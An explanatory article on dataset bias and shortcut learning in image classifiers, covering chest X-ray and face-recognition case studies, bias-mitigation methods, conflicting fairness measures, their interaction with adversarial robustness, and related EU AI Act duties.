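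A large network might then memorise the 50 exceptions individually. Its training loss would be close to zero, so further training would do little to make it rely on shape. It could still classify new pictures by their background.

### Hospital shortcuts in chest X-rays

A network can use the hospital where an X-ray was taken as a clue to the diagnosis, just as it can use grass or sand as a clue to the animal in a picture. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A separate network could identify the hospital system an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, so a network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH could use the source of an image to predict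 pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without considering the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the new NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the network's 0.931 was weak evidence that it could recognise pneumonia.

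The drop at Indiana could have had other causes, such as different patients or equipment, so the researchers also changed the training data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in images from one hospital as in images from the other, performance improved on new images with the same imbalance but not on images from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks were using the hospital as a shortcut. Performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons.

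Early COVID-19 researchers made the same mistake in a more extreme form. They had few X-rays of infected patients, so they often took the positive images from one collection and the negative images from another, which meant that the label could be predicted almost perfectly from the source. In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on such datasets. The networks had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere.

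DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues the networks used. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the edges of the image, the position of the shoulders and the small letters radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left or right. The researchers also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive, and it altered some of the same markers. These methods show where a network is sensitive but don't fully explain how it reaches its output. DeGrave and colleagues warned that even a good result at a new hospital does not rule out shortcuts, because staff there may follow the same practices. If radiographers everywhere X-ray the sickest patients in bed, for example, a network that detects the bed will do well in many hospitals.

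### Early tests of face software

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial gender classification programs on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures are for gender classification, not face recognition, which identifies individuals.

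Face-recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. A one-to-one comparison, such as a passport check, checks whether two photographs show the same person. A one-to-many search compares one photograph with those in a database, called a gallery. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

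In 2019, NIST reported that the accuracy of most face-recognition algorithms varied between groups. It had tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. False negatives varied much less, usually by a factor of less than three.

### The latest face-recognition figures

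Large differences between groups remain. In the slides from December 2025, NIST reports that one algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that group differences persisted in the newest one-to-one results, although the leading algorithms had changed.

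For one-to-many searches, NIST highlights a case in which the false-positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for East European women. Part of this gap came from the gallery, which contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, giving about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match. Adjusting for this leaves a difference of roughly 60 times per comparison. But the gap depends heavily on the algorithm, as NIST also highlights results in which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

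The UK published two detailed tests in December 2025. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec algorithm that British police used to search the Police National Database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The table's first results column shows how often the software found volunteers whose photograph was in the gallery, and the other columns show how often it returned a false match for volunteers who were not in it.

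| Threshold | Correct matches, all groups | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

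The false-positive rate for Black men at a threshold of 0.80 was 0.4%, so the average for Black people does not show the large difference between women and men. In these searches, a false match puts someone already in the database at risk of becoming a suspect.

Police can choose the setting. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the database used version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was available, and that Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias.

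In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the laboratory used the same volunteers to test the algorithm chosen for a new national service. The algorithm made no errors for any group at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale. At a threshold below that range, where 5% of searches overall gave false positives, the rate was 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those aged 42 to 76, but the laboratory reported no significant differences by ethnicity or sex. At a threshold well above the range, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers.

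The perfect result came from good photographs of only 401 people, and police images are often worse. In its *Summary* (2025), the Home Office promises to monitor the new service in use. Police searches still had problems in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors reported that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities and that some officers had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Such errors can contribute to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented US cases by March 2026.

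### What explains the differences between groups

Training data is probably a major cause of the differences in false positives. NIST attributes them to developers who neither train their algorithms on diverse data nor train them to equalise false-positive rates. In 2019, it found that several algorithms from Asian companies had no large difference between Asian and white faces in one-to-one comparisons, perhaps because those companies had trained them on more Asian faces. This correlation does not establish that training data was the cause, because companies differ in other ways and seldom disclose their data. NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, lists under-representation only as a possible cause and notes that most false positives involve people whose faces are physically similar.

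The two UK tests are further evidence that the algorithm itself contributes to ethnic differences in false positives. Both used the same volunteers and the same kinds of photograph, but only the Cognitec algorithm had large differences at the thresholds the laboratory analysed, so the faces alone cannot explain them. The tests do not show whether Idemia had better training data, a better training method or a better network design. Finding out would require an experiment that changed one of these at a time.

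NIST found large differences in false positives even with well-controlled portraits, and poor image quality may increase or reduce them depending on the algorithm. Image quality matters more for false negatives. NIST's examples are poor lighting that underexposes darker skin and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. More diverse training data might make an algorithm more tolerant of such photographs, but better lighting would deal with the cause directly.

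Differences in similarity scores exist before a threshold is applied, but the threshold determines how many errors result. In the Cognitec test, the false-positive rate for Black people was about four times the rate for white people at a threshold of 0.70, ten times at 0.75 and well over a hundred times at 0.80. The last ratio is very uncertain because the white rate was almost zero. Over the same range, the gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but also lost correct matches, more for Black volunteers (13%) than for white (9%) or Asian volunteers (2%).

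A threshold that works in a test may also fail in a larger gallery. The Police National Database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, according to Wilding and Boffey, about 105 times as many as the test gallery. At a threshold of 0.85, the overall false-positive rate in the test was 0.2%. If every comparison has the same independent chance of a false positive, the rate in the full database would be about 19%. Some algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery and would do better, so police need to test the threshold at full scale.

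Who the police search for also affects who appears among the false matches. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4% if police searched equally often for each of the six groups. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, Black women would make up 9% and white men 29%. Retraining the network would not remove inequalities that come from the choice of searches.

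### How dataset bias differs from adversarial vulnerability

Both failures can result from cues that predict the label but that a person would not use as evidence, such as non-robust features in adversarial attacks and shortcuts in dataset bias. With dataset bias, the network's error rate depends on the conditions of use. In the cow and camel example, the accuracy of the background rule equals the share of animals in their usual surroundings, which might be 99% on a dairy farm and 50% in a mixed zoo. An attacker who can edit the background can reduce the accuracy to zero by giving every animal the wrong surroundings. Such pictures are rare in ordinary use, but this doesn't protect the network because the attacker searches for the worst case.

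Bias also produces errors that recur for the same people or places. A Black woman whose photograph is in a police gallery faces a higher risk of a false match across repeated searches, even if no one intends it. An attacker, by contrast, may need only one error, such as a missed stop sign at a chosen junction.

The same cue can cause an accidental error or be used to deceive a network deliberately. A dermatologist's pen mark may cause a network to misclassify a harmless mole as malignant. A patient who wanted an insurer to pay for the mole's removal could draw the same mark on purpose, and the two photographs might look identical.

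The failures also need different tests. A developer can search for adversarial examples by altering existing test images, but needs correctly labelled examples from the conditions of use to measure the effect of dataset bias. For example, attacking images from one scanner will not show how the network performs on images from another scanner.

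## Ways of reducing dataset bias and their effect on robustness

Developers can reduce dataset bias when they collect the data, train the network, or turn its scores into decisions. Nearly every method requires someone to identify a misleading cue and record which images contain it. Some methods make a network easier to attack, and adversarial training can widen the gaps between groups.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that researchers often use to compare methods. Each image shows a waterbird or landbird pasted onto a background of water or land, and the network must classify the bird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, so a network can use it as a shortcut. Bird and background together define four groups, the smallest of which, waterbirds on land, has 56 training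 images. Worst-group accuracy is a network's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Average accuracy weights the groups by their share of the training data.

### Collecting and documenting data

The most direct remedy is to collect examples in which the cue and the label do not go together. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) built versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% when the background always matched, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of images, and 91.9% when it matched in half.

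A developer who cannot collect more images can discard some until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the data. Kirichenko and colleagues still cite a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for this method. So few images are probably enough because networks tested on Waterbirds are usually pretrained on ImageNet.

Other methods of reducing dataset bias depend on documentation, though documentation does not itself change a network's accuracy. For example, a developer can sort chest X-rays by hospital or scanner only if somebody recorded where each one came from. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that the makers of every dataset publish a datasheet stating how they collected the data, what it contains and which uses it suits.

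### Reweighting and group DRO

Reweighting keeps all the data but makes rare groups count for more in the loss. If each group's weight is the inverse of its frequency, an image of a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as one from the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Sagawa and colleagues achieved the same effect by drawing training images from every group equally often, which requires a group label for each image. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0%, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 95.1%.

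Equal weights do not guarantee equal results, because some groups are harder to learn. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training so as to lower the loss of the worst-off group:

min over θ of [ max over groups g of ( average of J(θ, x, y) over group g ) ].

This method has the same form as adversarial training, with the worst group in place of the worst perturbation. At each step, the software draws images from one group and multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with its loss. It then rescales the group weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network in proportion to the current group's weight. Every training image needs a group label, but the finished network can classify new images without one.

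Group DRO can fail if the network memorises its training images, because every group then has a loss close to zero, leaving no worst group to improve. Sagawa and colleagues found this when they trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

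### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary Waterbirds network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The earlier layers had detected both bird and background, but the last layer, which combines these features into scores, had given the background too much weight.

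In deep feature reweighting, the developer trains the network normally, then replaces only its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Only the images from which the developer draws this set need group labels. The table compares results on Waterbirds. It includes Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the training images the first misclassified.

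| Method | Group labels used to set the weights | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | None | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Reweighting | All training images | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | All training images | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Ordinary training (Kirichenko and colleagues) | None | 98.1% | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 93.3% | 86.7% |
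| Last-layer retraining | Validation images | 94.2% | 92.9% |

The 1.5-point lead of last-layer retraining over group DRO means little, because the two results for ordinary training differ by 11 points. Just Train Twice also needs some group labels, because its developers used them to choose settings. The loss of average accuracy matters less if combinations that are rare in the training data are more common in use. For example, if all four groups were equally common, group DRO's average accuracy would be at least 91.4%.

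Last-layer retraining cannot recover information that the earlier layers have lost. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer, and they got better results by using features from all layers. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-50 on pictures with painted textures also only partly reduced its preference for texture. The share of answers based on shape rose to 34.0%, far below the 81% that Geirhos and colleagues reached by training the whole network.

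A network can reach high worst-group accuracy and still detect the shortcut, as *BiasFlow* (2026) cautions. Last-layer retraining, for example, leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still contain the background features. A developer who later adds a new last layer for another task could bring the shortcut back.

### Setting decision thresholds

A developer can also keep the network unchanged and change how its scores are turned into decisions. In the cow and camel example, the network that uses both background and shape gives "camel" a confidence of 99% when the animal on sand is camel-shaped and 68% when it is cow-shaped, so it classifies both as camels.

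Suppose the developer accepts the label "camel" on sand or "cow" on grass only when the network is more than 90% confident. The decisions then follow the animal's shape. Average accuracy on the original collection falls from 95% to 90%, but accuracy on animals in unusual surroundings rises from zero to 90%. A single threshold for all pictures cannot achieve this. Requiring 90% confidence for "camel" everywhere corrects the labels of most cows on sand, but the system still misclassifies every camel on grass.

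Choosing such thresholds requires validation images with group labels, and applying them requires group information for each new case. For animal images, the system must detect the background, while for people it may need to know someone's sex or ethnicity and treat two people with the same score differently, which raises its own legal problems.

### How well the gains hold up

Methods that do well on Waterbirds often do worse elsewhere. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared seven methods, using the same network for every method on a given dataset. Group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups from 80.3% to 88.5% on CelebA. But it lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 27.2% on handwritten digits with seven misleading cues, such as background colour and texture, and from 44.8% to 26.4% on questions about photographs. None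 of the seven methods was best on all three datasets.

The number of groups was one reason for the failures. On the questions about photographs, group DRO scored 46.9% when Shrestha and colleagues divided the data into two groups and 10.8% when they divided it into 115. The results for blond men on CelebA also depended heavily on the mix of validation images used to choose the settings. A developer who doesn't know the conditions in which a model will be used may therefore choose the wrong settings.

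Gains were also uneven in more recent tests. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made most of their training sets small, with only eight images in each minority group, because medical data is often scarce. The table gives worst-group accuracy for four of their nine tests. The last row is for a real medical dataset, which they did not alter.

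| Task and misleading cue | Smallest training group | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, with sex as the cue | 8 | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Smiling, with a watermark as the cue | 8 | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Tumour tissue, with the hospital's image colours as the cue | 8 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
| Follicles | 93 | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

These tests put both methods at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, although it works better with new ones. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut. Bender had also helped to develop the method that did best overall, which generates artificial images to fill gaps in the data. That method relied on a second network, trained on balanced data, in place of a human expert. Still, the results reveal a practical problem in choosing between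 methods. The validation sets contained only two images from each minority group, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Methods that use no group labels in training can also be unstable. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that one such method had a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% (± 7.1 points) on Waterbirds, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training. Comparisons between papers are unreliable too, because researchers don't always rerun the older methods. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes its comparison figures from the original papers where possible.

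### Models trained on web-scale data

A vision-language model learns from images paired with captions, often hundreds of millions or billions of pairs from the web. It can then classify a picture without further training by choosing the description that matches best, such as "a photo of a sports car". *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 of these models on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may be misleading.

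Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. Guessing would score about 50%, so a buyer who relied on the ImageNet figures could choose a model that is worse than chance for at least one group.

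The amount of training data was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.41 on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also conclude that selecting the data carefully helps. Models trained on one selected collection of about 2 billion pairs had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The researchers attribute the whole gap to selection, but the two sets of models also differed in design.

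Their other results are less clear. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of a billion-pair collection both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the filtered version produced a score of 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for the unfiltered one. Filtering can evidently reduce one bias and leave another in place, so a developer has to test for each. Accuracy alone may not show why a model makes errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested 18 models of this type, warns that a low score can reflect confusion between similar classes as well as reliance on the background.

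### Why fairness measures conflict

Worst-group accuracy counts all errors equally, but a false alarm and a missed case can have very different consequences. Suppose a system flags people who may have a condition. Its precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Its miss rate is the share of people with the condition whom it does not flag, and its false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members who have the condition.

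In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

The formula follows from counting. In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and a system has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both. In the first group, 500 people have the condition and the system finds 400 of them. A precision of 0.8 means it also wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people without the condition, a false-positive rate of 0.20. In the second group, it finds 160 of the 200 people with the condition and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800. That rate is 0.05, so people without the condition are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

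Equalising the false-positive rates shifts the difference between the groups to precision or the miss rate. If both groups have a false-positive rate and a miss rate of 0.2, precision in the second group falls to 0.5, so half of its flagged members are flagged wrongly. If both groups instead have a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a precision of 0.8, the system misses 80% of the cases in the first group.

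Better data or a better network can reduce the gap in false-positive rates between the groups but not remove it, unless the system produces no false positives. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.05 in both groups, the false-positive rates are 0.05 and 0.0125. The difference falls from 15 percentage points to less than 4, but the ratio is still four to one because it depends only on the base rates.

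Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its developer replied that the predictions were about equally precise for both groups. Both claims could be true, because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

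Anyone choosing a measure should therefore start with the harm each error causes. If a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, equal false-positive rates are a natural priority. In cancer screening, a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan, so the miss rate matters more. Precision matters to an official deciding how far to trust a flag. Whoever chooses the measure should do so before seeing the results, since a vendor can otherwise pick whichever one makes its product look fair.

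The recorded base rate also needs checking, since it may differ from the true rate. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, just as the hospital software's cost figures partly reflected unequal spending. Whichever measure is given priority, a report should include the others, with the number of cases in each group. A gap between groups can close simply because the better-served group now gets worse results. On CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues found that gains for blond people came with losses for everyone else.

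### How each repair affects the other

Adversarial training lowers the average loss under attack, but its benefits can be very uneven. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training, using the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Without it, the attack succeeded on every image.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
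|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |

The cat class lost more than five times as much clean accuracy as the car class and gained about a quarter as much robustness. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class size does not explain the difference. Xu and colleagues point out that a traffic-sign classifier could likewise be robust on average but easy to attack on a few types of sign.

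Groups of people can also differ in how easily an attacker can change the network's answer, even if the network is equally accurate for each group. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) call this robustness bias. They compare the share of each group's correctly classified images that lie beyond a given distance from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the network's answer changes. In networks that estimate age from photographs of faces, images of Black people tended to be closer to the boundary than other images.

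Nanda and colleagues estimated these distances with attacks and with randomized smoothing, and checked the estimates on a simpler model for which exact distances are available. The attacks correctly indicated whether a group was more or less robust than the rest for 83% of 151 groups, and smoothing did so for 67%. An audit based on smoothing alone would therefore be weak evidence about a particular group.

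Conversely, making error rates more equal across groups can increase vulnerability. In *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained face classifiers with an extra penalty for differences between each group's loss and the overall loss. Strengthening the penalty made the groups' error rates more similar but moved images closer to the decision boundary. Attacks then turned correct answers into wrong ones up to 9% more often. The attack used only one step, so a stronger one might reveal greater vulnerability.

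A small example shows why the two aims can conflict. Suppose a classifier sorts items into two equally common classes using one number for each item. In the compact class, the number averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1. In the spread-out class, it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The classifier's only adjustable setting is a cut-off, above which it assigns an item to the spread-out class. The table shows three cut-offs calculated with formulas from Tran and colleagues. It assumes that an attacker can shift the number by 0.2.

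| Aim | Cut-off | Error, compact class | Error, spread-out class | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | −0.33 | 25% | 25% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Fewest ordinary errors | 0.24 | 11% | 35% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.39 | 8% | 38% | 23.1% | 26.8% |

The spread-out class is harder to classify, like the cats in CIFAR-10. Equalising the error rates moves the cut-off down, into a region with many items from the compact class, where a small shift changes more answers. Protecting against attacks moves the cut-off up, which adds errors to the class that already has more. This explains the direction of both experimental results, but it doesn't prove that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. A network can use more than one number to classify a photograph, and better features could improve both fairness and robustness.

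Several methods are designed to limit the trade-off. Xu and colleagues split the error under attack into ordinary errors and errors that only the attack causes. For cats, the total error is 82.7%, of which 34.8 percentage points are ordinary errors and 47.9 are caused by the attack. Their training method gives extra weight to any class in which either type of error is well above average. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) describes a way to balance both the classes that attacks start from and the wrong classes they lead to. Nanda and colleagues reduced robustness bias by adding a penalty for unequal distances to the decision boundary.

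The usual loss has no upper limit, so a few badly misclassified images can move the decision boundary a long way when the developer also penalises differences between groups. Tran and colleagues instead capped the loss for each image at 1, which reduced errors under attack. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still described the fairness of adversarially trained networks as unsatisfactory, so a developer who uses adversarial training needs to measure clean and robust accuracy separately for each group.

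## Regulatory duties on robustness and training data

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias and make the systems resilient to errors and attacks, including adversarial examples. It sets no minimum robust accuracy and no maximum gap between groups' error rates. A provider has to decide what levels are acceptable for its own system and be able to justify them to the authorities.

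A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must pass an outside safety assessment before sale under certain EU laws, as many medical devices must. A system is also high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or certain kinds of police work. Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, are not high-risk unless they profile people.

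### New dates and the exception for cars

The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The EU delayed the Annex III duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were late.

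A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays materially the same. This could discourage providers from retraining a biased network, because they would have to meet the full rules if retraining counts as a significant design change. Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which in the original Act was the final deadline for such systems already on the market.

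Road vehicles fall largely outside these duties. The Act's Annex I divides product laws into Section A, which covers medical devices and toys, and Section B, which covers road vehicles and aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended Article 2, under which very few of the Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. The Act instead changes the EU's vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI in cars. Carmakers already need official approval for each type of vehicle, and a United Nations regulation that the EU applies requires them to manage cybersecurity risks. A network that reads stop signs in a car, the standard illustration of adversarial vulnerability, is therefore not directly subject to the Act's rule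 on adversarial examples.

The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. Even for Section A products, the Commission may limit the Act's duties where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

### State of the art and acceptable risk

Article 8 requires providers to meet the high-risk requirements in light of the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) interprets the state of the art as widely accepted good practice at a given time. On that reading, a provider does not have to match the best research results, but it can't rely on a type of defence that researchers have repeatedly broken.

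Under Article 9, the provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible. The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must also choose its metrics and thresholds before testing.

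The remaining risk, called residual risk, must be acceptable, but the Act does not define "acceptable". *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* connects the question to proportionality and to the safety regulation principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Under that principle in British safety law, a company may omit a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The phrase "technically feasible" in Article 9 does not mention cost, so a literal reading would be stricter.

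Article 9 also requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to balance them appropriately. This is necessary because the technical remedies conflict. For example, adversarial training can lower clean accuracy or widen the differences between groups.

### When is a dataset "sufficiently representative"?

Article 10 applies to training, validation and testing data. The provider must document where the data came from and what it assumes the data measure, which should expose poor proxies such as health-care costs used in place of health needs. The provider must also look for biases that could endanger people, harm their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any it finds. The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible.

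The datasets must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. A company that sells a chest X-ray classifier for use with several types of scanner cannot rely on a test set from only one type, even if that set is separate from the training data. If the company states that the classifier is only for that type, the same test set may be adequate.

"Sufficiently representative" is better read as requiring enough examples from each group to train the system and to detect the errors that would matter in use than as requiring each group's share of the data to match its share of the people on whom the system will be used. If a group makes up 1% of those people, a proportionate test set of 30,000 face searches contains only 300 for that group. Even if none of the 300 produces a false match, the true rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence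 level. A police force running 100,000 searches a year for that group could then get 1,000 false matches. Getting enough examples may mean over-representing small groups, which Article 10 leaves room for by letting a provider meet the requirement with a combination of datasets.

Representative data do not guarantee equal error rates. The cat and car classes in CIFAR-10 are the same size, yet their error rates differed. A provider must therefore examine the system's results as well as the make-up of its data.

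### Sensitive data for correcting bias

A provider can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing which people belong to which group. EU data protection law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health and some other matters. The new Article 4a, which replaces a similar rule in Article 10, allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Cooley, the Commission had proposed a looser test, but Parliament and the Council restored the strict necessity requirement.

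The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must restrict access and reuse, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Article 4a also allows deployers, and providers of other systems, to process such data under the same safeguards if bias could cause serious kinds of harm, but does not require them to look for bias. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so a provider can compare women with men without relying on Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

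Some of these safeguards make testing harder. The provider is not allowed to give other parties access to the sensitive data, so an outside laboratory may have to recruit its own volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory did. If the provider deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may need to collect new data to check whether a later update has reintroduced the bias. Using different decision thresholds for different ethnic groups would be even harder to fit under Article 4a, because the system would need each person's ethnicity for as long as it was in use.

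### Accidents and attacks under Article 15

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Its examples include data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which it calls adversarial examples.

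*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that paragraph 4 of Article 15 covers unintentional causes and paragraph 5 covers deliberate ones. This differs from the usual vocabulary of machine learning, where "robustness" often means resistance to attack. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses the word in that sense when discussing Article 15, though it treats non-adversarial robustness separately. The wording of the two paragraphs supports Nolte and colleagues, since an "attempt" and a "designed" input both imply a purpose.

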